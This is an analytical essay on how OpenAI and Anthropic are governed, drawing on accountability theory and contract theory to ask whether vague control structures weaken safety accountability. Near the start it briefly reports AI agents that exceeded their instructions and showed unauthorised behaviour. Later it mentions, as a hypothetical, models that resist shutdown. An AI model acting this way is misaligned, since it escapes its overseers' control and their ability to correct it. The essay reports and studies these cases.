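# Strategic ambiguity in the control of AI labs and its effects on accountability

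## Who controls an AI lab, and what it means to hold someone to account

An AI lab is an organisation that trains large AI models and offers them to the public or to other companies. Training costs billions of dollars, so labs need investors. Investors normally expect to choose a company's directors, but they don't choose most of the directors at two of the leading labs. A charitable foundation appoints the whole board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and a trust elects most of the board of Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Both labs say these arrangements are meant to make control serve the public as well as the shareholders. The resulting division of power is vague, overlapping or unpublished in places. Strategic ambiguity is unclarity that someone deliberately leaves in place because they gain from it. Whether it makes a lab easier or harder to hold to account for safety is an open question.

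OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to delay a model called GPT-6.1 Astra shows why it matters who controls an AI lab. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the company's researchers had voiced concerns and that its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. The week before, the company had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that some of its AI agents had exceeded their instructions.

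Beaumont attributes the decision to "OpenAI" and quotes one executive. The story mentions no board or committee, though several bodies had some claim to be involved. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit at the top of the structure, says the remit of its Safety and Security Committee covers all of OpenAI. Not For Private Gain's *November update* points out that the Foundation can halt a model's release. The company has its own board, which supervises the chief executive, Sam Altman, who is also a founder and a director. Microsoft held about 27 percent of the shares when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, and a company that needs its investors' money has reason to listen to them.

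The delay did no visible harm, so nobody had to decide which of these had final authority. If the model had been released and its agents had done serious damage, someone would have had to explain the release to those entitled to ask about it.

### The legal forms

In an ordinary corporation, the shareholders elect a board of directors, the board hires and supervises the chief executive, and the chief executive runs the business. Directors owe the company and its shareholders a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for their benefit. Start-ups give their investors even more control. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how venture capital firms ask for board seats and preferred shares, which carry extra privileges, and so gain influence over who runs the company and whether it is sold.

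A nonprofit has no owners. It can earn money but cannot pay out profits, and its directors have a duty to serve its stated purpose. OpenAI began this way in 2015. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit, as a "capped-profit" company. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of their investment, and anything beyond that went to the nonprofit. With a cap of ten times, for example, a $1 million investment could return at most $10 million. The 2025 restructuring abolished the caps. All shareholders now hold regular equity, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

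OpenAI's for-profit arm, OpenAI Group, is now a public benefit corporation (PBC), and so is Anthropic. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must look beyond shareholders' returns. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, its directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated public benefit of developing advanced AI responsibly. The PBC form changes what directors may consider much more than it changes who can punish them. In its announcement of the trust, Anthropic conceded that the form does not make directors directly accountable to the general public, because only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them.

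The Long-Term Benefit Trust works through Anthropic's share classes. A company can issue classes of shares with different rights, and can separate votes from claims on profits entirely. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes Anthropic's five classes. Class A, which the public buys, has one vote per share. Class N, mostly for business partners such as Amazon and Google, has the same claim on profits but almost no votes. Employees receive Class E, which has votes on only a few matters. The two shares that matter most for control carry no claim on profits. A single Class F share gives the seven founders 50.1 percent of the general vote, and a single Class T share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect a majority of the board.

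The table shows who appoints whom. It draws on OpenAI's *Our structure* and, for Anthropic after its November 2026 share sale, on Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). The last row describes a lab in which one shareholder holds more than half of the votes and no special class of shares limits that shareholder's control.

| Company | Who appoints the directors | What other shareholders can do |
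|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Group | The OpenAI Foundation appoints all of them | Appoint none |
| Anthropic | The trust elects four of seven; a general vote elects three | Vote on the three seats, where the founders hold 50.1 percent |
| A lab with one majority shareholder | That shareholder elects all of them | Vote, without being able to change the result |

The power to appoint is only part of control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Clear control also doesn't guarantee accountability. A lab with a single controlling shareholder, as in the last row, has very little ambiguity about who is in charge, but nobody inside the company can hold that person to account.

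### What accountability requires

In everyday use, "accountability" can mean anything from openness to good behaviour. The Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens gave it a narrower meaning that people can check. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he defines it as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, regulator, parliament or superior. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, ranging from a fine or a veto to a ruined reputation. The forum need not impose any consequences, but Bovens argues that unless they are possible, the actor is only providing information.

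This rules out some things that companies call accountability. Publishing a safety report is transparency, which a forum needs, but it doesn't create a forum. Giving orders is control, and a body can give orders without asking anyone to explain what they did. Jain's statement about the delayed model also falls short, because reporters could question it but OpenAI had no duty to answer them.

The Foundation looks better on this test because it can impose real consequences by replacing the company's directors at any time. But the actor and the forum are largely the same people, since most Foundation directors also sit on the company's board. OpenAI says the overlap is meant to avoid "fragmented governance". Two members of the safety committee, its chair Zico Kolter and, since September 2026, Paul Christiano, attend the company's board only as non-voting observers. They come closest to a forum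 that can question the company's decisions without having voted on them.

### Too many hands and too many forums

A forum that wants an explanation has to find the right actor, which can be difficult. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) argued that when many officials contribute in many ways to a decision, it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. He called this "the problem of many hands". For example, the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 chose not to blame individuals, and Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, quotes the kind of sentence that resulted, "information was not shared". Someone who wanted to redesign the offices that had failed could not tell from this sentence whose offices they were.

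Bovens describes four ways for a forum to hold an organisation to account. It can treat the organisation as a single actor and fine the company. It can make the chief executive answer for everybody. It can hold every member answerable for the whole, which he thinks suits only small collegiate bodies such as cabinets. Or it can judge each person by their own contribution, which is the fairest method but requires the most information. An unclear division of authority obstructs some of these methods more than others. A court can fine a lab without knowing whether the safety committee or the chief executive approved a release, but it needs to know that to judge the committee's chair fairly.

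Thompson argues that fining companies is not enough. If only the organisation is responsible, its members are all equally to blame or all excused, and each has less incentive to be careful. He would name particular people in advance to oversee the organisation's structure, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they neglect it. He admits the irony that this creates more hands, though with better-defined jobs. Fan and Nguyen make a similar proposal for AI start-ups, a legally required safety committee at board level.

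Adding people or bodies with poorly defined roles would weaken accountability. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, argues against the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have", because if it excused one person it would excuse all the others too, and nobody would be responsible. When two bodies can each halt a model, each can make a similar excuse by saying that it relied on the other.

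Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility void, where several people's actions combine into an outcome for which none of them is responsible, from fragmented responsibility, where different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. If an engineer omitted a test and a director approved the release without asking about tests, responsibility for a resulting accident is probably fragmented. A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person or body can be made to answer, although several had some authority over it. Fragmented responsibility can become a gap if no forum has power over more than one of the fragments.

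The opposite problem arises when one actor answers to several forums that want different things. Koppell (2005), in *Pathologies of Accountability*, calls this "multiple accountabilities disorder". He distinguishes five meanings of accountability: transparency (revealing the facts), liability (facing consequences), controllability (doing what one's principal wants), responsibility (following the rules) and responsiveness (meeting people's needs). He argues that an organisation trying to satisfy conflicting versions of these will do its job badly, based on the first four years of ICANN, the body that administers the internet's address directory. One troubled young organisation is thin evidence for a general law, but the description fits a lab with both a mission and shareholders fairly well. Its safety committee may want to delay a release that investors want on time, and the company can use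 each side's demands as an excuse to the other.

Bovens thinks concepts as broad as Koppell's are too hard to test, and his own definition is indeed easier to apply to a company charter. Koppell's list better explains why two people can disagree about whether the same lab is accountable.

### Four things that pass for ambiguity

Critics often call a lab's whole structure ambiguous when they mean one particular defect. It helps to know which defect they mean, because different defects have different remedies.

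Some wording is simply vague. Anthropic's directors must balance three interests under a clause that sets no weights for them. Two conscientious directors could disagree about whether a risky release satisfies the clause, and a forum would have no firm standard for judging either. Better drafting can help, for instance by setting a measured level of risk above which the company may not release a model.

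A document can also be silent, meaning it has no rule for a case that comes up. Anthropic's founders vote their controlling share together, and they might deadlock. According to Lichtenberg, the drafters foresaw this and provided that if most of the founders cannot agree, the share is voted in the same proportions as the public's Class A shares. Without that rule, nobody could say how 50.1 percent of the vote should be cast. The remedy for silence is a default rule like this one, or a person with authority to settle cases the drafters did not foresee.

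Authority can overlap even when each rule is clear on its own. Not For Private Gain describes the OpenAI Foundation's right to appoint the company's directors as exclusive and its right to remove them as non-exclusive. Someone else can therefore also dismiss a director, perhaps one the Foundation wants to keep. The parties need an order of precedence to resolve such a conflict, because defining each right more sharply would not settle whose decision prevails.

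Another case is non-disclosure, where insiders have a text that outsiders lack. In October 2026, before Anthropic's public filing, the pseudonymous writer loops noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) that the agreement governing the trust was not public. Earlier versions of the company's charter had required 61 percent of the directors, or the director elected by investors, to approve certain matters listed in a secret agreement. Such a list can be exact, and the people who signed it know what it covers, as would a judge who read it.

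The announcement of the trust had a similar gap. Anthropic disclosed that "sufficiently large supermajorities" of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, but did not give the figures. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything that shareholders disliked. Publishing the figures would have answered much of this objection, but redrafting the clause without publishing it would not have.

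### How to tell whether anyone meant it

The best evidence that a text was made unclear for strategic reasons is its drafting history, since unclear wording is not evidence of strategy by itself. If an early draft contains a number and the final version doesn't, somebody took it out, and there may be a record of why. Part of the drafting history of Anthropic's trust is known. Anthropic wrote a forerunner, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into investment documents in 2021, and then had lawyers and scholars look for weaknesses in the design. Carelessness is therefore an unlikely explanation for whatever remained open. This doesn't show that Anthropic wanted to be unclear, though. The company said it left room to change the trust because the trust was an experiment and it wanted to be able to correct it.

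A refusal to clarify suggests strategic ambiguity when clarifying would be easy, for example when a company would only have to release a percentage that already exists. Even then, the company may be keeping a promise of confidentiality to its investors, so the refusal shows that the silence is deliberate but doesn't show the motive. The weakest of the three signs is that some party gains from the ambiguity, because almost any gap in a charter benefits someone. This sign is more useful for ruling out the strategic explanation, which fails if no party gains from the gap.

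Much ambiguity arises without anyone planning it. OpenAI's structure combines decisions made in 2015, 2019 and 2025 for different purposes. Thompson observes that an organisation's design often results from many decisions and non-decisions over a long time, and that some of the people responsible have since left. Bovens describes "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". Some ambiguity is also unavoidable, because nobody drafting a charter in 2021 could have listed what a model might do in 2026.

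People who inherit an ambiguous structure can still become responsible for leaving it ambiguous. Thompson holds officials responsible if they had the authority and knowledge to repair a flawed structure but did not, and he does not excuse ignorance that they have cultivated. Once the people who can close a gap have been told about it, leaving it open is their choice, even if someone else created it.

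## Why parties leave terms vague on purpose: contract theory

Parties to a contract can sensibly leave a gap in it, because closing the gap may cost more than they expect to save or because the gap may be useful to them. Contract theory, the branch of economics and law that studies how people design agreements, offers explanations of both kinds. Scholars developed these explanations mostly with takeovers, employment and supply contracts in mind, so each applies to an AI lab only to the extent that its assumptions hold there.

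### Who decides what the contract leaves open

Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't settle what each party must do in every situation that could arise. Almost all contracts are incomplete, so somebody has to decide what happens in the situations they don't cover. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), Grossman and Hart distinguish specific rights, which the parties list in the contract, from residual rights, which cover everything else. If listing rights is expensive, it can make sense for one party to buy all the residual rights over an asset, which is how Grossman and Hart define ownership. The drawback is that the other party loses the control that the buyer gains.

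A charter can therefore be vague about what should happen but clear about who decides. If no rule covers publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), whoever holds the residual control rights decides, and a forum knows whom to question. The problem is much worse when it is unclear who holds those rights, because then no one is clearly responsible for decisions the rules don't cover.

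*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) explains why it matters who holds these rights. Its example involves a yacht, a chef, a skipper and a rich customer. At a cost of 100, the chef can learn a style of cooking that is worth 240 to this customer and nothing to anyone else. The three can't write a contract about it in advance, so they bargain afterwards. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef has to share the 240 with the other two, gets 80, and doesn't learn. If the customer owns the yacht, the chef doesn't need this particular skipper, so the chef splits the 240 with the customer alone, gets 120, and learns. The owner's only power in the model is to keep people off the yacht, but who holds that power determines whether the chef learns.

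The problem gets worse in a variant where Hart and Moore divide the yacht, giving the galley to the chef and the hull to the skipper, although neither part is useful without the other. The customer now needs the consent of two owners instead of one, and keeps a third of what his efforts produce instead of half. Hart and Moore conclude that assets that depend on each other should have a single owner. A lab's weights and computers also depend on each other, but a foundation might control the weights while a cloud company owns the computers.

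Whether the power to hold up a project is a defect depends on what the arrangement is for. Hart and Moore count the total gain to the people who bargain, so anyone who can hold up a project lowers the total. But a mission guardian, a body with power to override investors for the sake of a mission, exists to hold up some projects. Hart and Moore also note that control rights and profit rights needn't go together, and Anthropic's Class T share separates them completely.

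Hart and Moore acknowledged in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) that the theory had been attacked for lacking rigorous foundations, and they built a model to supply them. *Assets, Attributes, and Ownership* raises an objection that matters more for labs, which is that economists in this tradition implicitly assume owners can enforce their residual rights perfectly. An owner who can't find out what is going on, or can't afford to act on it, has much less control than the theory implies.

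### Authority without information

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a principal, such as a board, has formal authority, and an agent, such as a chief executive, looks for projects and recommends one. Each may or may not learn what the projects are worth. If the principal learns this, she picks the project she prefers. Otherwise, she approves whatever an informed agent recommends, because choosing blindly would be worse.

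Suppose the board formally has the final say on every decision, but informs itself in only 20 percent of cases, while the executive does so in 90 percent. The board makes its own choice in 20 percent of cases. In another 72 percent (90 percent of the remaining 80), it approves the executive's choice, and in the last 8 percent neither knows enough to start anything.

Some ordinary conditions shift real authority towards the agent. A principal with too many activities to supervise has little time for each, and if a decision is urgent she investigates less before approving it. Several principals who share the benefits of supervision may each leave the work to the others. If the principals want different things, the agent may gain or lose real authority. A veto from one of them may become more likely, but the agent may also play them off against each other. This case is about as close as the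 model comes to overlapping authority in a lab, and the model has no general result for it.

The agent may also withhold information from the principal. Aghion and Tirole show that if their interests differ enough, an agent whom the principal can overrule does better by keeping what he knows to himself. A safety committee's veto could thus deprive the committee of the information it needs to use that veto well.

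The rubber-stamping result assumes that the agent's favourite project is at least acceptable to the principal. Aghion and Tirole discuss an exception that fits a dangerous model better, in which one project would do the principal real harm and the agent has hard information, meaning evidence that the principal can check. Even an ignorant principal can then refuse to approve anything until the agent has ruled out the harmful project. A committee with little expertise could likewise refuse any release without test results that it can check. This policy is worth much less if the company can offer only its assurance.

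Some principals let the agent go ahead without approval but keep the right to stop the project later at a cost. Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation. The principal steps in only if she discovers a loss that exceeds the cost of stopping. This can work for a service that a company runs on its own computers, but not for a model whose weights are already public, because stopping it may be impossible.

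### Reasons to leave a term vague

Vague terms cost less to write than precise ones but more to enforce. Scott and Triantis (2006), in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, compare the front-end costs of negotiating a contract with the back-end costs of going to court over it. Suppose a careful definition costs $1 million to negotiate and a trial over a vague one costs $20 million. The vague one is cheaper as long as the chance of a trial is below 5 percent. Thomas (2025) offers a decision tree for such choices and discounts later disputes. Scott and Triantis add that the parties can make vague terms more attractive by agreeing in advance who has to prove what in court, and to what standard.

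This reasoning works best if the people who save on drafting also pay for the trial. Choi and Triantis (2010) point out in *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design* that they often don't. A manager who may have moved to another firm before any dispute has little reason to spend weeks on definitions. Investment bankers are often paid when the parties sign, and vague language makes signing easier because each side can read it the way it wants and because it can conceal an issue that would have ended the talks. The term "artificial general intelligence" in OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft may have done this. Such a bargain can suit both signatories and leave the dispute to their successors or the public. Choi and Triantis doubt that this explains vagueness in the largest deals, where clients watch their advisers closely.

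A party can also leave a term out to hide what it knows. Spier (1992), in *Incomplete Contracts and Signaling*, proves that when drafting or enforcement is costly, parties with private information write less complete contracts than they would if they shared the same information. Someone who asks for a detailed divorce clause before a wedding makes the other person wonder why. According to the economist Rasmusen, a party who proposes an extra term fears that the other will infer private information from it. A founder who asked investors for a clause about models that resist shutdown would prompt them to ask whether the lab had seen such a model.

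Choi and Triantis have a good objection to the idea that parties leave terms vague for fear of hinting at trouble. Companies in takeovers negotiate precisely about what happens if the deal collapses, including the fee a buyer must pay for walking away. People who were afraid to hint at trouble would avoid that subject too. Instead, these companies leave vague the conditions under which the buyer may walk away.

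Bernheim and Whinston (1998), in *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity*, argue that a well-designed contract can be vague even when precise drafting is easy. They distinguish observable conduct, which the parties can see, from verifiable conduct, which they can prove to a court. When some of the conduct that matters is unverifiable, it is often best to leave verifiable conduct unspecified too.

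Say a foundation can see that its company runs sloppy safety tests but couldn't prove it to a judge. Sloppy testing saves the company 10, while a delayed release would cost it 20. A judge could easily verify the release date. If the contract fixed that date, the foundation would have no way to respond to sloppy tests, and the company would save its 10. If the contract let the foundation choose the date, a company that expected sloppy tests to cause a delay would test properly. This works only if the foundation notices the sloppiness and is willing to delay the release. The foundation must also not use the same power to extract concessions from a company that tests well.

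Rasmusen gives a related reason to leave a measurable term out of a contract. A salesman whose pay depends on his own sales will spend no time helping other salesmen, so a better contract might not mention sales at all. A bonus for passing listed safety tests could likewise draw effort away from dangers that nobody knows how to test for.

Sanga, who develops and tests Bernheim and Whinston's idea, calls it the "strategic ambiguity hypothesis", but it involves only a limited kind of ambiguity. The foundation in the example has wide discretion, and everybody knows that the foundation has it. The argument supports giving a named body freedom to respond to what it sees, but not leaving people unsure which body has that freedom.

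The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield took up a similar question about laws in *Weighing the Value of Vagueness* (1994), and argued on economic grounds that more precision isn't always an improvement. Under a precise rule, companies know exactly how far they can go, so if legislators have drawn the line in the wrong place, every company can go right up to it. If the rule is vague, a company that fears a penalty may keep its distance, though a bolder one may not.

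Courts can also make vague terms clearer over time. Improbable Research's *‘Optimally Vague’ contracts and their benefits to society* (2018) quotes a paper in which Gennaioli and Ponzetto argue that the best contract is vague even if courts are very imperfect. They call vague clauses a public good, because rulings on them become precedents that help others write more complete contracts. A dispute inside a lab that ends with a settlement or a resignation sets no precedent, because no court rules on it.

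### When an expensive court helps

Choi and Triantis argue that the cost of litigation can be useful to the parties to a contract. They study material-adverse-change clauses, which let a buyer abandon a takeover if something seriously damages the target company before the deal closes. The parties could replace the vague word "material" with a number, such as a 15 percent drop in quarterly earnings, but they rarely do.

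In their main example, the target is worth $100 million to the buyer if it is healthy and $50 million if it is damaged. It is worth $80 million to the seller if healthy and $40 million if damaged. The seller can prevent the damage by spending $40 million, which is worth doing because it saves the buyer $50 million.

A precise clause lets the buyer leave if a free indicator, such as reported earnings, is low. Suppose the indicator is right 75 percent of the time and the price is $100 million. A seller who protects the company ends up with $60 million. If she neglects it, she still gets the full price in the 25 percent of cases where the indicator doesn't show the damage, and renegotiates to $50 million in the rest. She therefore neglects it, because that gives her an average of $62.5 million.

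Under a vague clause, the seller has to sue to hold the buyer to the deal. A trial costs each side $25 million, and the court is right only 60 percent of the time. If the seller neglected the company, suing would give her a 40 percent chance of gaining $60 million, the price minus what the damaged company is worth to her. That is $24 million on average, less than the trial would cost her, so she doesn't sue and is left with a company worth $50 million to her. She would have done better to protect it. The court is less accurate and more expensive than the indicator, yet the seller behaves better under the vague clause because the expense deters her from suing after neglecting the company.

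The margin in this example is $1 million, so the negligent seller would sue if a trial cost $23 million. The expense can also deter honest people. If the buyer tried to walk away from a healthy company, the seller wouldn't pay $25 million for a 60 percent chance of gaining $20 million. Choi and Triantis avoid this problem by assuming that the seller makes all the offers, so the buyer gains nothing by threatening to walk away. They acknowledge that the benefit requires the ratio of litigation costs to stakes to fall within a certain range. Rulings must also be somewhat accurate, and the party that sues must pay before it knows the outcome.

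A vague clause can also help an honest seller prove that her company is sound. In another example, the seller already knows whether it is. If she can signal this only by asking for $100 million, the buyer accepts one time in five. With a clause based on the indicator, the buyer accepts four times in five. With the vague clause, the buyer always accepts, because the owner of an unsound company couldn't afford to enforce the deal.

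### A trigger or a standard

Suppose the founders of a lab must choose between a precise trigger and a vague standard, and a dangerous release would do 100 units of harm to the lab's mission. The precise trigger, perhaps a score on a test of whether a model can help make weapons, catches 60 percent of dangerous releases, and the board loses nothing by applying it. A vague standard such as "unreasonable risk" covers all dangerous releases. But the board loses 30 units in fees, delay and goodwill when it invokes the standard, and a judge upholds its decision with probability p.

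The trigger prevents a loss of 60 on average. The standard prevents a loss of 100p on average, but invoking it costs 30. The standard is therefore better only if 100p − 30 > 60, so p must be above 0.9. If invoking it costs 5, p only has to be above 0.65. The table shows how the answer changes with who pays and how fast the judge rules.

| Who pays, and when the judge rules | Net value of the standard | The standard beats the trigger if |
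|---|---|---|
| The board pays 30 | 100p − 30 | p > 0.9 |
| The board pays 5 | 100p − 5 | p > 0.65 |
| The board pays 30 but recovers it if it wins | 130p − 30 | p > 0.69 |
| The company pays everything | 100p | p > 0.6 |
| The board pays 30, and half the harm happens before the ruling | 50p − 30 | Never |

Takeover disputes give a rough idea of p, and it isn't encouraging. In one of the few cases Choi and Triantis knew of in which a court found a material adverse change, the clause contained a dollar threshold. In 2018 a Delaware court released the German company Fresenius from its $4.75 billion contract to buy the drug maker Akorn, a decision that Hwang's *Collaborative Intent* (2022) calls "unprecedented". *Some Thoughts on Akorn v. Fresenius*, from Adams on Contract Drafting, treats the 246-page opinion as a good indication of how expensive and messy fights over vagueness become. Buyers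 with strong cases may settle, so the small number of victories doesn't prove that courts reject good claims. But a board relying on a vague standard would be unwise to assume a p of 0.9.

Adding words to a vague term doesn't necessarily help. *Mythical Adverse Effect* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) reports that the average definition of a material adverse effect nearly tripled in length over two decades, and describes the tailoring as inefficient. Many of the additions are exceptions, which Choi and Triantis note can be vague too. For example, one common exception covers general downturns unless the target suffers "disproportionately".

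The founders could also require the company to bring the case to the judge. Suppose the board's halt stands unless the company challenges it, a challenge costs the company 30, and the judge is right 75 percent of the time. If the release is worth 100 to the company, challenging a justified halt gains it 25 on average, which is less than the challenge costs, so it doesn't bring one. Challenging an unjustified halt gains it 75 on average, so it does. The expense deters challenges to justified halts, as in the takeover example. But if the release is worth 1,000, challenging even a justified halt gains 250 on average, and the company will challenge every halt. If a lab's next funding round depends on a release, the release may well be worth that much relative to the legal bill.

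If the board is itself the judge and its halt is final, p is 1, and the standard beats the trigger by 70 to 60 even at the higher cost. But the directors may not act. Suppose they feel only a quarter of the mission's loss, or 25, but bear the full cost of 30. Halting a dangerous release would leave them worse off by 5, so they let it proceed, whereas an automatic trigger doesn't depend on their willingness to act.

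The founders could also combine the two, using the trigger and keeping the standard for the 40 percent of dangerous releases that the trigger misses. The combination is worth 60 + 0.4 × (100p − 30), which beats the trigger alone whenever p is above 0.3 and beats the standard alone at any p. Merger lawyers already combine the two. When Pfizer agreed to buy Wyeth, Wyeth promised to use "reasonable best efforts" to preserve its business and not to spend more than $50 million on any single acquisition.

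Anyone who defends a purely vague charter therefore has to explain why adding a number would do harm. A judge might treat the threshold as permission for everything below it, which would lower p for the standard. Bolton quotes the economist Benjamin Klein's related point that a party can use court enforcement of explicit terms to exploit the other side. If a model scored just below the threshold, the lab could demand that the board allow its release, even if the board had good reason to fear the model. This risk depends on the drafting, because founders can state that passing the test is necessary for a release but not sufficient.

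### When outsiders bear the harm

The parties to a takeover bear most of the consequences of their own drafting, but if someone uses an AI model to make a weapon, most of the victims will never have signed anything. This undermines contract theorists' usual assumption that renegotiation is good because informed parties change a term only if they all gain. If a release would earn a lab and its investors 50 and cost strangers 100, the lab and its investors could all gain by waiving the safety trigger, however precise it was.

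Clear terms protect outsiders only if someone who will defend their interests must agree before the terms are waived, or has standing to sue over the waiver. The power of a shareholder supermajority to change Anthropic's trust therefore matters, because shareholders could take away even a precise mandate from the trustees when that mandate constrains them.

Disputes over vague terms also tend to end in private bargains. In 2007 two investment firms, Kohlberg Kravis Roberts and Goldman Sachs, invoked a material-adverse-change clause to leave an $8 billion deal for the audio company Harman without paying a $225 million fee. They bought $400 million of Harman's convertible notes instead. The settlement may have suited both sides, but it didn't establish whether the clause applied. If a lab's board and chief executive privately settled a dispute over releasing a dangerous model, the public wouldn't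 learn whether the release had broken the rules.

A court can also rule on a disputed takeover before the sale closes, while the judge can still order it to go ahead. If a lab releases a model during a dispute, the judge may have nothing useful left to order. Choi and Triantis's argument depends on a ruling that comes in time to change the outcome, so it applies to a lab only if a rule keeps the model unreleased until somebody decides the dispute.

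A board that can halt a release on its own authority doesn't need to go to court, and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has that power. For the committee, p is better understood as the chance that a halt survives pressure from the chief executive, staff and investors. That chance depends partly on informal promises that no court would enforce.

Courts can still assign liability after harm occurs. Aghion and Tirole describe a legal view that a principal should be liable for damage its agent causes, especially if the agent can't pay for it. They report growing support among legal specialists for making this liability depend on real authority, so that a parent company with few subsidiaries to supervise would bear more liability than a parent with many. Vague lines of authority would make such a rule hard to apply.

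The rule could also change how companies organise themselves. Aghion and Tirole note that strict liability may lead owners to split up their companies, which appears to have happened in the United States after new environmental liability rules. Supervising less would be an easier way for a lab's board to reduce its exposure.

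## Promises that courts cannot enforce: relational contracts

Courts could not enforce many of the promises that matter inside an AI lab. A chief executive may promise a safety team enough time to finish its tests, or a nonprofit parent may signal to its company that it won't interfere in ordinary business. A relational contract is an informal understanding like these that people keep because they value their future dealings with each other. If such understandings work well, a vague charter may do little harm, because people who trust each other can settle the points it leaves open as they come up.

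The idea came from studies of ordinary business. In 1963 the legal scholar Stewart Macaulay wrote about "non-contractual relations" between companies. According to Bozovic and Hadfield, his work and later that of Ian Macneil emphasised trust and repeat dealing as informal ways for companies to hold each other to their word and adapt to events. In *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001) took the word "relational" from Macneil and modelled such informal agreements mathematically. They note that even a 1,700-page contract between General Motors and the United Auto Workers union had important gaps that the two sides covered informally.

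A relational contract can depend on conduct that the parties observe but couldn't prove in court, such as sloppy safety testing. But no court will enforce the agreement, so each party must find it worthwhile to keep it.

### When a promise holds

Suppose that keeping a promise preserves a relationship worth 10 a year to the person who made it. People value a later gain less than an immediate one, so each year of waiting multiplies its value by a discount factor, here 0.9. Next year's 10 is worth 9 today, the following year's is worth 8.1, and so on. If the relationship could go on indefinitely, its future is worth

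10 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 90.

If breaking the promise ends the relationship for good, the person loses 90. A temptation of 50 is therefore too small to make her break it, but a temptation of 200 is large enough. More generally, if G is the gain from breaking the promise, V the yearly value of the relationship and δ the discount factor, the promise holds as long as

G ≤ V × δ / (1 − δ).

V includes only what the person would lose by breaking the promise, so Baker and colleagues subtract the value of the best arrangement available after a breach. If she could get 5 a year elsewhere, she would lose only 5 a year, or 45 in total, which is less than the temptation of 50, so she would break the promise. The discount factor matters even more. It is low for someone who is impatient or who expects the relationship to end soon anyway. At a factor of 0.5, the future of a relationship worth 10 a year is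 worth only 10 in total.

Both parties have to resist the temptation to break their promises, so Baker and colleagues compare the sum of their temptations with the relationship's future value to them both. They also show that ownership changes the temptations. Suppose a supplier makes something worth 60 to a customer and 20 to anyone else, and the customer has promised to pay 50 for it. If the customer owns it, he saves the whole 50 by breaking his promise. If the supplier owns it, the customer still has to buy it. He would pay 40, halfway between 20 and 60, and so save only 10. But a supplier who owns the product also has a reason to waste effort on making it attractive to other buyers, because that raises the price she can demand.

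A company therefore can't reproduce the incentives of an outside market by promising to act like one. For example, a lab might promise its own safety testers the same independence that an outside testing firm would have. If the in-house arrangement creates no more value than hiring the outside firm, the lab loses nothing in the long run by breaking its promise and hiring the firm, so any immediate gain is enough to tempt it to do so.

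### Unclear promises are easier to break

The calculation so far assumes that everyone recognises a breach. Suppose the wording is so unclear that the other party recognises a breach only 40 percent of the time. The expected loss from breaking the promise falls to 0.4 × 90 = 36, which is less than the temptation of 50, so the promise no longer holds. For it to hold against that temptation, the other party has to recognise a breach at least 56 percent of the time.

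Unclear wording can also make people see breaches that didn't happen. If there is a 10 percent chance each year that a false accusation ends the relationship, its future is worth about 43 instead of 90, even to someone who always keeps her word. She then has less to lose, so a smaller gain could tempt her to break it. A partner could reduce this problem by overlooking doubtful cases, but that would also protect people who cheat in them.

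Informal promises therefore don't have to be vague, and often shouldn't be. Baker and colleagues avoid calling them "implicit" contracts because the word suggests vagueness, and the parties often need to understand the terms clearly. In *Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities*, Gibbons and Henderson (2011) distinguish two problems that such a contract has to solve, which are credibility (whether people believe the promise) and clarity (whether they agree on what it means). They argue that a person might, in principle, acquire credibility instantly, but that clarity may take time. Staff may believe a new chief executive who says that safety comes first, and still not know how she would respond to an alarming but ambiguous test result two days before a launch until she faces one.

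Formal documents can make it clearer whether a promise has been broken, even if nobody ever goes to court. *Scaffolding* (Hadfield and Bozovic, 2012) found that companies in highly innovative industries, like other companies, relied on reputation and repeat business to enforce their agreements, but used formal documents and legal advice much more. In the paper's model, the documents give both sides a common way to decide whether conduct is a breach. In the example above, a document that raised the recognition rate from 40 to 60 percent would raise the expected loss to 54, and the promise would hold against a temptation of 50. A lab therefore has a reason to write precise rules that is separate from the cost of a lawsuit.

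### Authority on loan

Delegation inside an organisation is often a relational contract. *Informal Authority in Organizations* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1999) assumes that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority exists only at the top. The boss can still promise not to overturn decisions, and the promise holds if it satisfies the condition above. *Building an Equilibrium* (Gibbons, Grieder and colleagues, 2021) quotes the earlier paper's description of the subordinate's decision rights as "loaned, not owned".

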